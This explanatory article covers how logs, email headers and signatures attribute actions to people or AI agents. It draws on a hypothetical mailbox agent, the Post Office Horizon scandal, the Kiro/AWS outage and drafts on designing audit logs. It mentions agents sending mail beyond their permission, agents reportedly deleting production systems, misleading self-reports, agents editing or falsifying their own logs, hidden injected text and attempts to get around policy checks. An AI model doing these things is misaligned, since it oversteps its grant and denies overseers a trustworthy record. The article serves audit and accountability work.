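# Action attribution and log integrity when AI agents and people share the same systems

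## What a log entry or byline can and cannot show

Action attribution means establishing which person, AI agent or program took an action on a computer system, and on whose authority. Investigators rely mostly on logs, the running lists of events that software keeps, and on bylines. A byline is any mark on a piece of work that names its maker, such as the "From" line of an email or the author field of a code change. AI agents (AI systems that use tools to send email, run commands or change files) now often use the same accounts as people, which makes logs and bylines harder to interpret.

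### One email, four records

Suppose Hanna, a purchasing manager, has connected an agent to her mailbox to sort messages and draft replies. At 16:12 on a Tuesday, a supplier receives an email from her address accepting an 8% price rise. Hanna says she did not send it. When she asks the agent, it replies that it saved a draft for her to review. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) open *Auditable Agents* with a similar case, in which an agent sends an email on an operator's behalf and the recipient reports the next day that the email disclosed information it should not have. They think that with most deployed agent systems, nobody can say with confidence what happened, whether it broke policy, or who was responsible.

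Hanna's company has four records. The agent's own summary is the easiest to get and the weakest evidence. The model writes it after the event from whatever text is in its context. If that text omits the sending step or includes a misleading message, the summary can be wrong even when it is detailed and confident.

The harness is the software that runs the agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the record of the run. Suppose its log has a line for saving a draft at 16:09 and nothing after that. This is better evidence than the summary, because a program wrote the line at the time and not on request. But the log comes only from the harness, and whoever administers the machine can edit the file. The agent can edit it too if it can run commands there with the same permissions.

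The mail server keeps a log too, and ordinary users cannot edit it. In Exchange, a widely used mail server, an entry includes the operation, the type of sign-in, the client program and its IP address, according to Microsoft's *Mailbox audit logging in Exchange Server*. The sign-in type is owner, delegate or admin. Under Microsoft's definitions, the same agent sending the same email can be logged as any of the three, depending on how someone set up its access. An agent that signs in as Hanna counts as the owner. If it has its own account and permission to send for her, it counts as a delegate. If it reaches the mailbox through an application with the right to impersonate users, it counts as an admin.

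The client details might settle the matter. Redmond (2022), in *Microsoft Reveals Audit Gap for Delegate Send Actions*, printed the entry for a message he had sent from his phone, and it includes an application identifier and the words "Outlook-iOS". If Hanna's 16:12 entry has the identifier of the agent's software, she has a good case. If the agent works by operating the mail program on her own laptop, the entry shows her client and address and doesn't help. Administrators can also exempt a user from this log in Exchange, so that none of that user's mailbox actions are recorded. Exchange deletes entries after 90 days by default.

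*Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), the standard for email headers, puts a message's author in the "From" field and the "agent" that transmitted it in the "Sender" field. ("Agent" here has its older meaning of anyone or anything that acts for another.) The standard gives the example of a secretary who sends a message for someone else. When the author and transmitter are the same, programs should leave "Sender" out, and readers should take its absence to mean that they are the same. An AI agent that sends email from Hanna's account will normally produce no "Sender" line, so under the standard the supplier should conclude that Hanna both wrote and sent the email.

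The sending program fills in both fields, so they are only as reliable as that program and whatever checks the server applies. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein contrasts the 1982 standard, which defined "Sender" as the authenticated identity of a person, system or process, with later wording that asks only for a mailbox. He also warns that readers cannot assume "From" conveys anything useful. The "Received" lines are more reliable because the rules in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *5.2.8 DATA Command* require every receiving server to add one and forbid mail programs from changing the earlier ones. These lines can show which machines handled the message on its way to the supplier, but not who or what was using Hanna's account when it was sent.

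### One account, one person

The server put Hanna's name on an email that her agent sent because it checks credentials and cannot tell who is using them. It first performs authentication, which means checking that whoever is connecting holds a valid credential for an account, such as a password or a secret key. It then performs authorization, which means deciding what that account may do, such as read a certain folder or send from a certain address. After a successful login, the server commonly issues an access token, a string of characters that a program presents with each later request in place of the password. Many tokens work for whoever holds them. Hanna's agent received one when she clicked "allow". The server was working correctly when, at 16:12, it checked a token, found it valid for Hanna's account, and recorded that account in the log.

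When an agent uses a credential that names only the person, security engineers call it impersonation. Other tokens name both the person and the agent. An impersonating agent's log correctly records which account acted, but the reader has to infer which human being, if any, did. Microsoft makes this inference in its documentation almost without acknowledging it. The documentation introduces sign-in types as a classification of who is responsible for an action, then defines the owner as the account associated with the mailbox.

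For a long time, investigators could reasonably assume that an account's owner had taken the actions logged under it. Employers gave each employee an account and forbade password sharing, and delegate permissions let an assistant handle the boss's mail from their own account. People did share passwords, and thieves and malware did use other people's accounts, but investigators could treat those cases as exceptions. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a proposal for tracing agents to their owners, concedes that human attackers create the same attribution problem. It adds that agents act through many of the same accounts and networks as people and leave many of the same kinds of metadata.

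Agents commonly work under shared accounts or a person's identity. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, in which 68% could not clearly tell human from agent activity, 43% used shared service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents operate under human identities. A company that sells identity management for agents paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* also lists reusing a person's credentials for an agent as a common mistake, because nobody can then tell the two apart in the audit log.

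When an employee came under suspicion, investigators could check the employee's story against the server's log, which the employee usually had not written. An agent can use the account, it or its harness can write the log, and the agent can then explain what happened in fluent prose. In the case of Hanna's company, the agent's summary and the harness log both stop at a saved draft. That agreement should add little if any confidence, because the model may have written its summary from the history the harness keeps, in which case the two records are not independent. A coherent, detailed explanation is also weak evidence, since a language model can produce one for something that did not happen about as easily as for something that did.

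### What a signature adds

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct two different texts with the same one. Someone who recorded a log's hash last week can therefore check today whether anyone has edited the log since. Anyone who can replace both the log and the recorded hash can still hide an edit, so designers link hashes into chains or trees and keep copies elsewhere.

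A digital signature ties data to a key. In *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures*, Schneier (2000) explains how this works with a signer called Alice. She has a private key, also called a signing key, which she keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a document, her computer performs a calculation on the document and the private key and attaches the result, which is the signature. Anyone else can check it by performing a different calculation on the document, the signature and the public key. The check succeeds only if the signature was made with the private key and the document has not changed since.

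Schneier objects to what people conclude from this. He wrote that he had signed thousands of documents but had never done the calculation himself, because his computer did it. The signature proves that the key was present in some computer at the time. Concluding that Alice put it there takes a small further inference, but concluding that she meant to sign this particular document takes a much larger one, which the mathematics does not support at all. He imagines her in court, conceding that her key signed the document but insisting that she never saw it.

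In 2000 that defence depended on a rogue program that showed one text on the screen and signed another. Hanna can make it without one, because she installed the software herself and gave it access on purpose, and it may have used her key exactly as configured. Her company's mail server probably added a signature as well, under the scheme specified in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011). The owner of an internet domain uses the scheme to accept "some responsibility" for a message, and it is designed to keep the signer's identity separate from that of the purported author. The supplier can therefore use the signature to check that the email came with the company's authority, but not to tell whether it came from Hanna or the agent.

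NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has asked the public how to achieve non-repudiation for agents, meaning evidence strong enough to refute a later denial. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

### Four faults

"The log is wrong" can refer to at least four different problems, which are worth distinguishing because fixing one usually doesn't fix the others.

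**A log can record a real action under the wrong name.** For example, it may correctly show that an email left the mailbox at 16:12 but name Hanna as the sender when the agent sent it. Hashes and signatures don't help, because they would preserve the wrong name. The agent has to be given its own identity before it acts. Ordinary software bugs cause the same error. Redmond found that Exchange had logged messages sent by mailbox owners as if someone else had sent them with delegate permission. The mislabelling seems to have gone on for months, and he guesses that nobody noticed because everybody trusted the log.

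Between 28 January and 26 March 2022, Exchange Online failed to generate some of the log entries for email sent by delegates, after a change to Microsoft's logging software. Microsoft could not restore the missing entries because they had never been created. An empty search result for a delegate's email from those weeks therefore does not show that the email was never sent. To rely on an empty result, an investigator needs a complete log, in which every action of the relevant kind has an entry. One way to get this is to route all such actions through a gateway, a component outside the agent that logs each one. Sealing the log does not make it complete, because a seal covers only the entries that were written.

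**An entry altered later.** Someone changes "sent" to "saved as draft" in the harness log on Wednesday morning. This is a failure of integrity, which means that recorded entries stay unchanged, and cryptography helps here. Nian and colleagues grade the protection in four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can modify entries undetected. At the second, an append-only log allows no deletion or reordering. At the third, a hash-chained log links the entries so that changing one breaks the links after it. At the fourth, a signed log lets a third party verify it without relying on the system that produced it. The top two levels make a log tamper-evident, meaning that they reveal changes but don't prevent them.

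**An entry can be false when it is written.** If the harness sends Hanna's email but logs it as "saved as draft", every later check of the log will pass. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness falsify its own record in 28 runs, and the hash chain over that record verified every time. The only remedy is an independent record, written by a party that saw the action itself and that neither the agent nor its harness controls. For Hanna's email, the mail server is such a party.

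A vendor's "tamper-proof agent logs" therefore help with one of the four faults, and it may not be the one relevant to Hanna's email. The line about the draft could be false, or someone could have rewritten it. The send could be missing from the harness log, and the server's entry could have the wrong name on it. Every record could also be correct, if the agent saved a draft at 16:09 and Hanna tapped "send" on her phone three minutes later and forgot.

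### Who did it and who answers for it

Suppose the client details show that the agent sent the email. That establishes who sent it, but not who should bear the cost of the price rise. Hanna may have told the agent to "sort out the supplier", or the supplier's last message may have contained hidden text instructing the agent to accept. The agent's vendor may have shipped it with automatic sending switched on, or the IT department may have given it permission to send emails when permission to draft them would have been enough. The correct log entry would be the same in each case, even though a different party would be at fault.

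A NIST glossary defines "accountability" in two ways. One is the requirement that an entity's actions can be traced uniquely to that entity, and the other is the principle that an individual is answerable to proper authority for loss or misuse. Logs can provide the tracing, but answerability depends on duties, on what someone knew or could have foreseen, and on the law.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of liability for agents, argues that a court cannot consider whether a human was negligent until somebody has identified the AI that acted and tied its actions to its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The paper also points out that, other things equal, people who deploy agents have a motive to keep that link hard to find. The principal need not be the person whose name is on the account.

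Mistakes in tracing who acted probably lead to mistakes in blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged stories in which one party tells another to make money and the second decides on its own to do it by hacking banks. In some versions a human instructed an AI, and in others an AI instructed a human. Participants assigned more causality and more blame to whichever party did the hacking. Sending an email about prices is very different from hacking banks, but if the same tendency applies, people who see Hanna's name in the "From" line will blame her as the one who acted, even when she had only asked for a draft.

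## Documented cases of actions charged to the wrong actor

The largest documented case of people being blamed for what a computer recorded did not involve AI. In 2000 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system operated by Fujitsu, in all its branches. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches under contract, began to find that Horizon showed more cash than they had in the till. The Post Office held them liable for the difference and in many cases treated it as evidence of a crime.

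Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Press accounts of the public inquiry's first report give slightly different figures. The Independent reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted, while SBS's *Report lays bare suffering from UK Post Office scandal* reports that nearly 1,000 were prosecuted and all but 50 to 60 were found guilty. Some went to prison, some went bankrupt, and the inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result. In May 2024, Parliament passed a special Act quashing the convictions.

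### How Horizon produced a shortfall

Most of what outsiders know about how Horizon worked comes from a High Court case that a group of sub-postmasters brought against the Post Office. The judge's ruling, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), describes how a branch closed its accounts every four or five weeks. Horizon kept a running total of the cash and stock the branch should have, based on every transaction since the last closing. The sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock and typed in the result. If the count was lower than Horizon's total, the branch had a shortfall.

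Horizon recorded only a calculated total and a typed-in count. The Post Office inferred theft from the difference between them, which is valid only if the calculated total is right.

Sub-postmasters had to make up a shortfall of less than £150 at once, but could ask for time to pay larger sums. They could not trade in the next period until they had accepted Horizon's figures, and Horizon had no button for disputing them. Godeseth, a senior Fujitsu engineer, testified that the Post Office had decided against one. Sub-postmasters could phone a helpline, but Horizon kept no record that they had raised a dispute. The Post Office nevertheless argued in court that accepting the figures meant agreeing to them, and Fraser rejected the argument. A logged approval is poor evidence that someone agreed if the software gave them no way to refuse.

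The Post Office argued that sub-postmasters had caused the shortfalls through carelessness or crime. Fraser found a material risk that Horizon itself had caused any given unexplained shortfall between 2000 and 2017. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had left lasting errors in branch accounts. Both experts agreed that the version in use from 2017 was much better. In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the chair was satisfied that a number of Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew that the system showed illusory gains and losses.

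### Callendar Square, 2005

One of these bugs is named after the Callendar Square branch. On the afternoon of 14 September 2005, a staff member there noticed that a colleague's transaction was missing from the system, so she entered it. Staff then found that several business deposits had also disappeared, and re-entered them. Meanwhile, transfers between the branch's own stocks of cash and goods had been recorded twice. When the sub-postmaster closed the accounts, the branch was £6,414.46 short.

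The missing transactions had probably been there all along. In its notes on this type of fault, Fujitsu told support staff to warn branches not to re-enter transactions that seemed to be missing, because they would reappear after a restart. In September 2005 someone added that the fault was occurring every week. But when the sub-postmaster rang the helpline, staff told him to carry on and close the accounts. Horizon then had the deposits recorded twice and counted them twice in the cash the branch should have held.

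This sub-postmaster was better placed than most, because his area manager investigated and took his side. Fujitsu's support desk also agreed that something had gone wrong. The Post Office team that could move losses into a holding account was willing to do so for the deposits if Girobank, which had received them, confirmed the duplication. It refused to do so for the transfers, which made up more than half of the loss. Girobank had its own record of the deposits, but the transfers had taken place entirely inside Horizon, so presumably nobody else could verify them.

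The Post Office eventually admitted the bug. Godeseth accepted in court that similar problems went back to November 2000. The entry was false when it was written, which is one of the four faults a log can have, so a hash chain would not have detected it.

### Entries made from Fujitsu's offices

Fujitsu's support engineers could also change a branch's accounts remotely. Until 2010 each branch stored its transactions on its own counter computers, and a program called Riposte copied them to Fujitsu's data centres. When an engineer inserted a transaction at a branch counter, Riposte added the counter number, the time and the ID of whoever was logged on there, as it did for any other transaction. The engineer's transaction therefore appeared with the sub-postmaster's ID if the sub-postmaster was logged on, and with a blank ID if nobody was.

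Before the trial, the Post Office's position was that anyone could spot such entries. Godeseth wrote in his first witness statement that they would have a counter number above 32, which no branch counter could have. A colleague had told him this, and it was wrong. He explained in court that downstream programs ignored entries with numbers above 32, so engineers had to use an ordinary number for a correction to take effect. Some engineers tried to be transparent by writing "counter 11" for a correction to counter 1, or by attaching a comment, though the branch could not see the comments. For entries injected at Fujitsu's own servers, the engineer's identity was in the raw audit data but not in the standard extracts, and sub-postmasters had access to neither.

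The truth came out because Richard Roll, who had worked on Fujitsu's support team from 2001 to 2004, said in a witness statement that the engineers could and did change branch data without the sub-postmaster knowing. Fujitsu's head of support called Roll's evidence inaccurate and misleading, then had to correct his own statement. Godeseth, who had worked on Horizon for about 20 years and described himself as its designer, said he learned how the entries actually appeared only in the weeks before the 2019 trial, years after the convictions.

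Fujitsu made one such correction after Horizon recorded a sale of 1,000 US dollars, worth £484, at one branch on 26 November 2007 with no matching payment. Left uncorrected, the entry would have given the branch an unexplained gain. With the Post Office's knowledge, Fujitsu inserted an equal and opposite transaction to cancel the entry. An engineer wrote in the incident ticket that the branch was unaware and "it's best that the branch is not advised".

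After the correction, the branch showed a loss of $1,000. Another entry in the ticket attributed this to "a genuine loss at the branch", which Fraser called insupportable. In his view, Fujitsu's two corrections, to the branch's accounts and the Post Office's central accounts, should have been for the same amount but were not. The Post Office's barrister offered a different explanation, that the second change had not affected the branch's accounts, but Fraser found that the documents did not support it. The people at the branch could not have worked any of this out, because they did not know that Fujitsu had inserted anything.

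Two faults combined here. The original sale record was already false when Horizon wrote it. The correction was a real action by an engineer, but a branch that found it in its accounts could easily have mistaken it for one of its own entries. When Riposte added a logged-on sub-postmaster's ID to such a correction, it attributed the engineer's action to the wrong person.

### Nobody can count the changes

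Fujitsu replaced the branch-based system in 2010 with one that held all the data centrally. In the new system, about 30 support engineers had a database role that let them do almost anything. One engineer wrote that they used it "when we go off piste". Fujitsu's design reserved the role for emergencies, but the whole team had it permanently.

Before 2009, no log recorded what privileged users did. From then until July 2015, the log recorded only when they logged on and off. Both experts thought even the later logs were of little use as evidence of remote access. The sub-postmasters' expert counted 2,175 uses of the powerful role between 2009 and 2019, or about one every working day. Fujitsu's head of support expected that nearly all of these were routine and changed no transactions, but he had not examined the logs.

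Godeseth said that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever used these powers to alter transaction data in the newer system. Fraser gave this no weight. He was surely right, because the logs did not record the actions themselves, so Godeseth would not have known even if someone had altered data every week.

The gap in the logs also limits what anyone can conclude about the convictions. The judgment establishes that engineers could insert entries that looked like a sub-postmaster's, and that they sometimes changed branch data. How many shortfalls this caused, and whether it caused any particular person's conviction, remain unestablished. The evidence that bugs caused shortfalls is much stronger.

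### User error as the default

Roll testified that when Fujitsu's engineers investigated a shortfall and could not explain it, "it was assumed that the postmaster was to blame". Fraser accepted this testimony because many of Fujitsu's own tickets were consistent with it.

In March 2010, for example, a sub-postmaster was moving £4,000 between two stocks of cash when the system crashed and printed two receipts for the transfer. Horizon recorded £4,000 going out and £8,000 coming in, which left the sub-postmaster with a £4,000 loss. The engineers worked on the problem for weeks without finding the cause. In one change request, they attributed the loss to "a system fault". But for a time someone set the cause of the defect on the ticket to "General – User", although Fraser found nothing to suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

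At the trial, a Fujitsu manager also presented a statistical analysis of how the team had closed its tickets, as evidence that software errors were rare. Fraser rejected it as wholly unreliable. If engineers record unexplained losses as user error, a count of the tickets will make it look as if users cause most of the errors.

### A receipt from outside

Angela Burke cleared up her own case in days. She was an assistant at the post office in Newport, Brough, where her husband was the sub-postmaster. On 9 May 2016, during a national outage, a customer withdrew £150. Burke saw the approval on her screen and paid him. After he left, a receipt printed with the words "Recovery failed", and when she checked the transaction log, the withdrawal was not in it.

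This time Horizon had no record of a £150 withdrawal that the branch had paid out, so the branch would have been short by that amount at the next closing. Burke closed the branch for the morning and went through every transaction. She worked out who the customer was, found his house, and learned that he still had a receipt. Then she went with him to his bank, where a cashier printed a statement showing the withdrawal. The Post Office corrected the account.

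At the trial, the Post Office's barrister suggested that it would have done so anyway and called this a "relatively small" point, but Fraser thought it was a major one. Fujitsu had already identified the technical problem at the branch, but an internal document shows that the payout was still not accepted, even though Burke had told the Post Office about it. The bank's independent record persuaded them that the cash had been paid out.

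Few people would do this for £150, and it would be impossible for most shortfalls. Burke knew within minutes which transaction was missing, it involved an outside bank, and the customer was willing to help. A sub-postmaster who discovered a £6,000 shortfall at the end of a five-week period usually had none of these advantages.

### The presumption that computers work

Sub-postmasters on trial also had to contend with a legal presumption in the criminal courts of England and Wales that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant can show that the software may not have been working properly, whoever relies on the evidence has to prove that it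 was.

Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact to show first that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended that Parliament repeal the section without replacing it. The current presumption replaced this rule in 2000, the year Horizon arrived in the branches.

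A defendant need only raise a doubt to rebut the presumption, but sub-postmasters had little access to the evidence that could raise one. They could look at their own transaction logs for 42 days, later 60. Only the audit data showed which buttons somebody in the branch had pressed, and the Post Office had to request it from Fujitsu, which had a system of charges for such requests. The tickets describing known bugs were internal to Fujitsu. A defendant could honestly say "I didn't take the money and I don't know why the figure is wrong", but that would not rebut the presumption.

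The government has argued that the presumption was not the main cause of the miscarriages of justice. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the government blamed deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, and pointed out that no change to the presumption can protect against a party that misleads the court. This objection has some merit. Section 69 would have required a witness to vouch for Horizon, and the obvious witness was a Fujitsu engineer. Godeseth, who seems to have been honest, repeated to the High Court a colleague's wrong account of remote entries. But the objection is weaker than it seems. A prosecutor who has to show that a system worked must at least ask the supplier about known faults, which the presumption made unnecessary, and a witness who vouches for the system can be cross-examined.

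Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence from January to April 2025. It proposed that any change should apply only to evidence that software generates, such as output from Horizon-style accounting programs and automated fraud detection. The change would not cover material that a device captures or records, such as photographs, breathalyser readouts, and emails or text messages between people.

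The ministry wants the reform to cover evidence generated by AI, while communications between two people would be out of scope. The email that Hanna's agent sent to her supplier doesn't fit either category well, because software generated it but it looks like a message between two people. A court would have to know who wrote the email to decide which rule applies, and the parties may disagree about that.

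In February 2026 the law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament in favour of an amendment that would have set admissibility requirements for computer evidence. Its briefing, *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), presents the requirements as a safeguard against another Horizon. That month, a sponsor of the amendment complained in the House of Lords that she had yet to hear the outcome of the call for evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). When the Lords returned to the subject on 10 March, peers expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases, and to leave the presumption unchanged. Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" (Parallel Parliament) and asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

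In the same debate, Lord Beamish described Capture, the software that some branches used before Horizon. It ran on floppy disks rather than a network, and he said the program was wrong. When he first raised the matter, the Post Office replied that it had no information about Capture, so campaigners and former users had to reconstruct how it had worked. By March 2026 the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal. The convicted person had already died, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

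### Kiro and the AWS outage

Horizon's errors were attributed to people. In a dispute in early 2026, a company complained that the press had done the reverse and blamed an AI agent for a human mistake.

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, suffered a 13-hour interruption. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes on its own, and that it had decided to delete and rebuild the system. The newspaper's sources were four unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. One said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable". According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate"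 a customer-facing system*, the AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator, and no second person had to review what they did.

Amazon responded the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and had led to no customer inquiries. The Decoder reports that a spokesperson also called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, but Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

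The accounts of the December outage conflict less than their tone suggests, and both could be true. The newspaper's sources describe who made the change. In its statement, Amazon explains why the system allowed the change and does not deny that Kiro did the deleting. An engineer may have had a role with too many permissions, and an agent working under that role may have used them to delete something it should have left alone.

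Amazon's comparison with a manual action is fair regarding permissions, since a person with the same role could have deleted the same system. But calling the deletion "user error" doesn't address whether a person would have chosen to do it. Amazon also told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true, but the overall rate of mistakes doesn't show what happened in December.

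Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming a misconfigured role rather than the product. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, so readers can't judge what they could have seen or whether they had a grievance. AWS wrote an internal report on the outage but has not made it public. An outsider would need the log entry for the delete command, the identity under which it ran, and a record of what the engineer had asked for and approved to settle the matter.

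No public evidence suggests that AWS's logs were wrong. But if Kiro was using the engineer's credentials, which AWS advises its customers against, the log entry for the deletion would name the engineer, and someone reading only that entry would agree with Amazon.

Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This should help whichever account of the incident is correct, because a second person now has to review a change before it goes live and can later say what the change was and which person or agent proposed it.

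## Deciding what to record, who writes it and how long to keep it

AWS can supply the facts that would settle the dispute over Kiro only if its systems recorded them at the time. Nian and colleagues point out that an investigator has only the record that survives and cannot restore a field that nobody captured. A company therefore has to choose the fields before its agent starts work.

The first task is to list the agent's consequential actions, meaning those that someone might later dispute. Nian and colleagues include tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents, but not everything that goes on inside the model. For each kind of action, the company then decides which fields an entry needs, which system writes it and when to delete it. For Hanna's mailbox agent, the result might look like this:

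| Action | Fields | Writer | Keep for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a message | Time, agent, message identifier, hash of the text | Mail server | 1 year |
| Agent sends an email outside the company | Time, agent, account, recipient, hash of the text and attachments, approval reference, whether delivery succeeded | Mail gateway | 6 years |
| Hanna approves an email | Time, Hanna's account, recipient, hash of the text she saw | Authorization server | 6 years |
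| IT changes the agent's permissions | Time, administrator, old and new permissions | Authorization server | 6 years |

Reading a message belongs on the list even though it changes nothing, because a supplier's message may contain hidden text that steers the agent. An investigator would want to know which messages the agent had read before it accepted the price rise.

### Five properties of a usable record

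Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor should be able to reach: what the agent did, in what context, whether that complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each of these five parts depends on a different property of the record.

Action recoverability has two measures: the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and the share of necessary fields preserved for each logged action, averaged over those actions. The first can be high when the second is low. If an agent queries a customer database 1,000 times and the log has 1,000 lines reading "database query", the first measure is 100%, but nobody can tell which customers the agent looked up.

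Lifecycle coverage concerns what happened around the action, such as retries, fallbacks and approvals. Suppose the log shows that an agent read some customer records and then sent an email, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier version, or that the agent reworded the email, tried again and got a person's approval. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to get around the check. Nian and colleagues measure both the share of phases in the log and the amount of activity in the missing ones, since a log with nine phases out of ten may lack a single step or a thousand. They acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Recording the start and end of each phase might solve this, but they leave the problem open.

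Policy checkability means that a program can decide from the record alone whether the agent followed a rule. Programs can check rules such as "this tool needs prior approval" this way, but not yet rules that depend on meaning, such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer".

Responsibility attribution requires a record of the whole chain, from the person who gave the instruction to the program that carried it out. One agent might hand a task to another, which picks a third-party plug-in, which calls an outside service. A typical log records only the last call, so it correctly identifies the program that acted but omits the agent that started the task. The remaining property, evidence integrity, means that the entries are protected against later changes.

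Nian and colleagues argue only informally that these five properties are enough. They define a system as auditable if it meets certain thresholds, but give no guidance on where to set them, and they have not carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. The framework is still useful as a checklist for choosing fields, especially for lifecycle coverage. Their survey found that earlier work neglected lifecycle coverage and integrity the most.

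### What one missing field costs

Suppose Hanna's company has a rule that the agent may email people outside the company only after a person approves the message. To check whether the agent followed the rule, an auditor needs each email's recipient and approval. The March log lists 400 emails, each with the time, agent, account and any approval reference, but nobody thought to include the recipient.

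Sixty of the emails have an approval. Each of the other 340 complied if it went to a colleague and broke the rule if it went to an outsider, but the log does not show which. The auditor therefore can't report either compliance or a violation for these emails, and needs a third verdict, which Nian and colleagues call "undecidable".

They prove a general version. Let R be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let K be the set of fields that an auditor can recover from all the entries relevant to the rule. They count the rule as decidable only if R ⊆ K, meaning that every required field is also in K. If the rule requires the recipient but no entry contains it, the recipient is in R but not in K, and the rule is undecidable. This result does not depend on the number of entries, so logging another 10,000 emails in the same format would not help.

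Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from their definition of "decidable". But a missing field makes every rule that depends on it impossible to check. Without the recipient, the company also can't check that the agent never writes to competitors, that it accepts prices only from the supplier concerned, or that it sends no more than 20 messages a day to any one address.

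The result is slightly too strong if taken literally. The auditor can clear the 60 approved emails without knowing the recipients, because those emails complied no matter who received them. The missing recipient field still matters for the unapproved emails, which are the ones the auditor is looking for.

A second record can also make the rule hold, because K covers everything the auditor can recover from any source. For example, a mail gateway's delivery log normally lists the recipients. To use it, the auditor has to match each line in one log to a line in the other, which is hard if the agent sent several emails within a few seconds. Designers therefore add a correlation identifier, a code that every system copies into its own entry for the same action.

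Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs an example in which missing records prevent an auditor from determining whether a rule was followed. A firm requires every external email with an attachment to fall within a grant, a permission that an authorization server issues and records. For one email, the agent's entry has neither a grant nor a correlation identifier, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable". Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because a grant may have existed even though no surviving record shows it. Zhao thinks auditors should report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

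### The minimum fields in the AIMS draft

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a framework for agent identity. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, wrote the original draft. An IETF working group adopted it and in September 2026 replaced it with a version called AIMS, for AI Identity Management System. Most of the framework is about how agents prove who they are, but the July text, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), also has a list of what audit logs must record at a minimum:

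- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system on whose behalf it acts, if there is one
- the tool or resource it is using
- the action it requested and whether the system authorized it
- the time and a correlation identifier
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal or restriction of access, and the reason

An entry like this would have saved Hanna's company much of its trouble, because it would have identified the agent as the sender and Hanna as the person it was acting for.

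However, Zhao observes that the list includes the action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. An entry reading "send email, allowed" meets the minimum, but it can't show whether any rule about recipients was followed. Zhao proposes adding the arguments and notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, already recommends logging them.

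The list also has no field for the outcome, so a reader of the log would not know if an authorized email bounced. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, is better on this point, though it predates AI agents. It calls for audit records that establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything involved. The last item arguably covers the recipient.

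The AIMS draft leaves much to each company, including the rules that agents must follow, the criteria for compliance and the retention period. It also leaves the format open, according to IETF's *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), a separate draft that proposes a signed record of each authorization decision. Two companies could record all seven items and still produce logs that no common tool can read. Because AIMS is still a draft, nobody has a legal duty to follow it.

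### Recording the writer and the moment of writing

An entry is easier to evaluate if it identifies who wrote it. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (IETF, 2026), another draft, has every participant in a task write its own records and makes logging by an independent third party optional. Third-party logging should probably be required for consequential actions, since a harness that misreports one action may misreport others. Zhao suggests naming a second writer, such as a gateway, for every class of consequential action and routinely comparing its log with the agent's.

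*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a complete log format for agents. The first version, from March, had no field for who or what wrote an entry. Sharif added one in an August revision, and it may stay empty only if the agent wrote the entry itself. A second new field shows whether the entry was written before, during or after the action.

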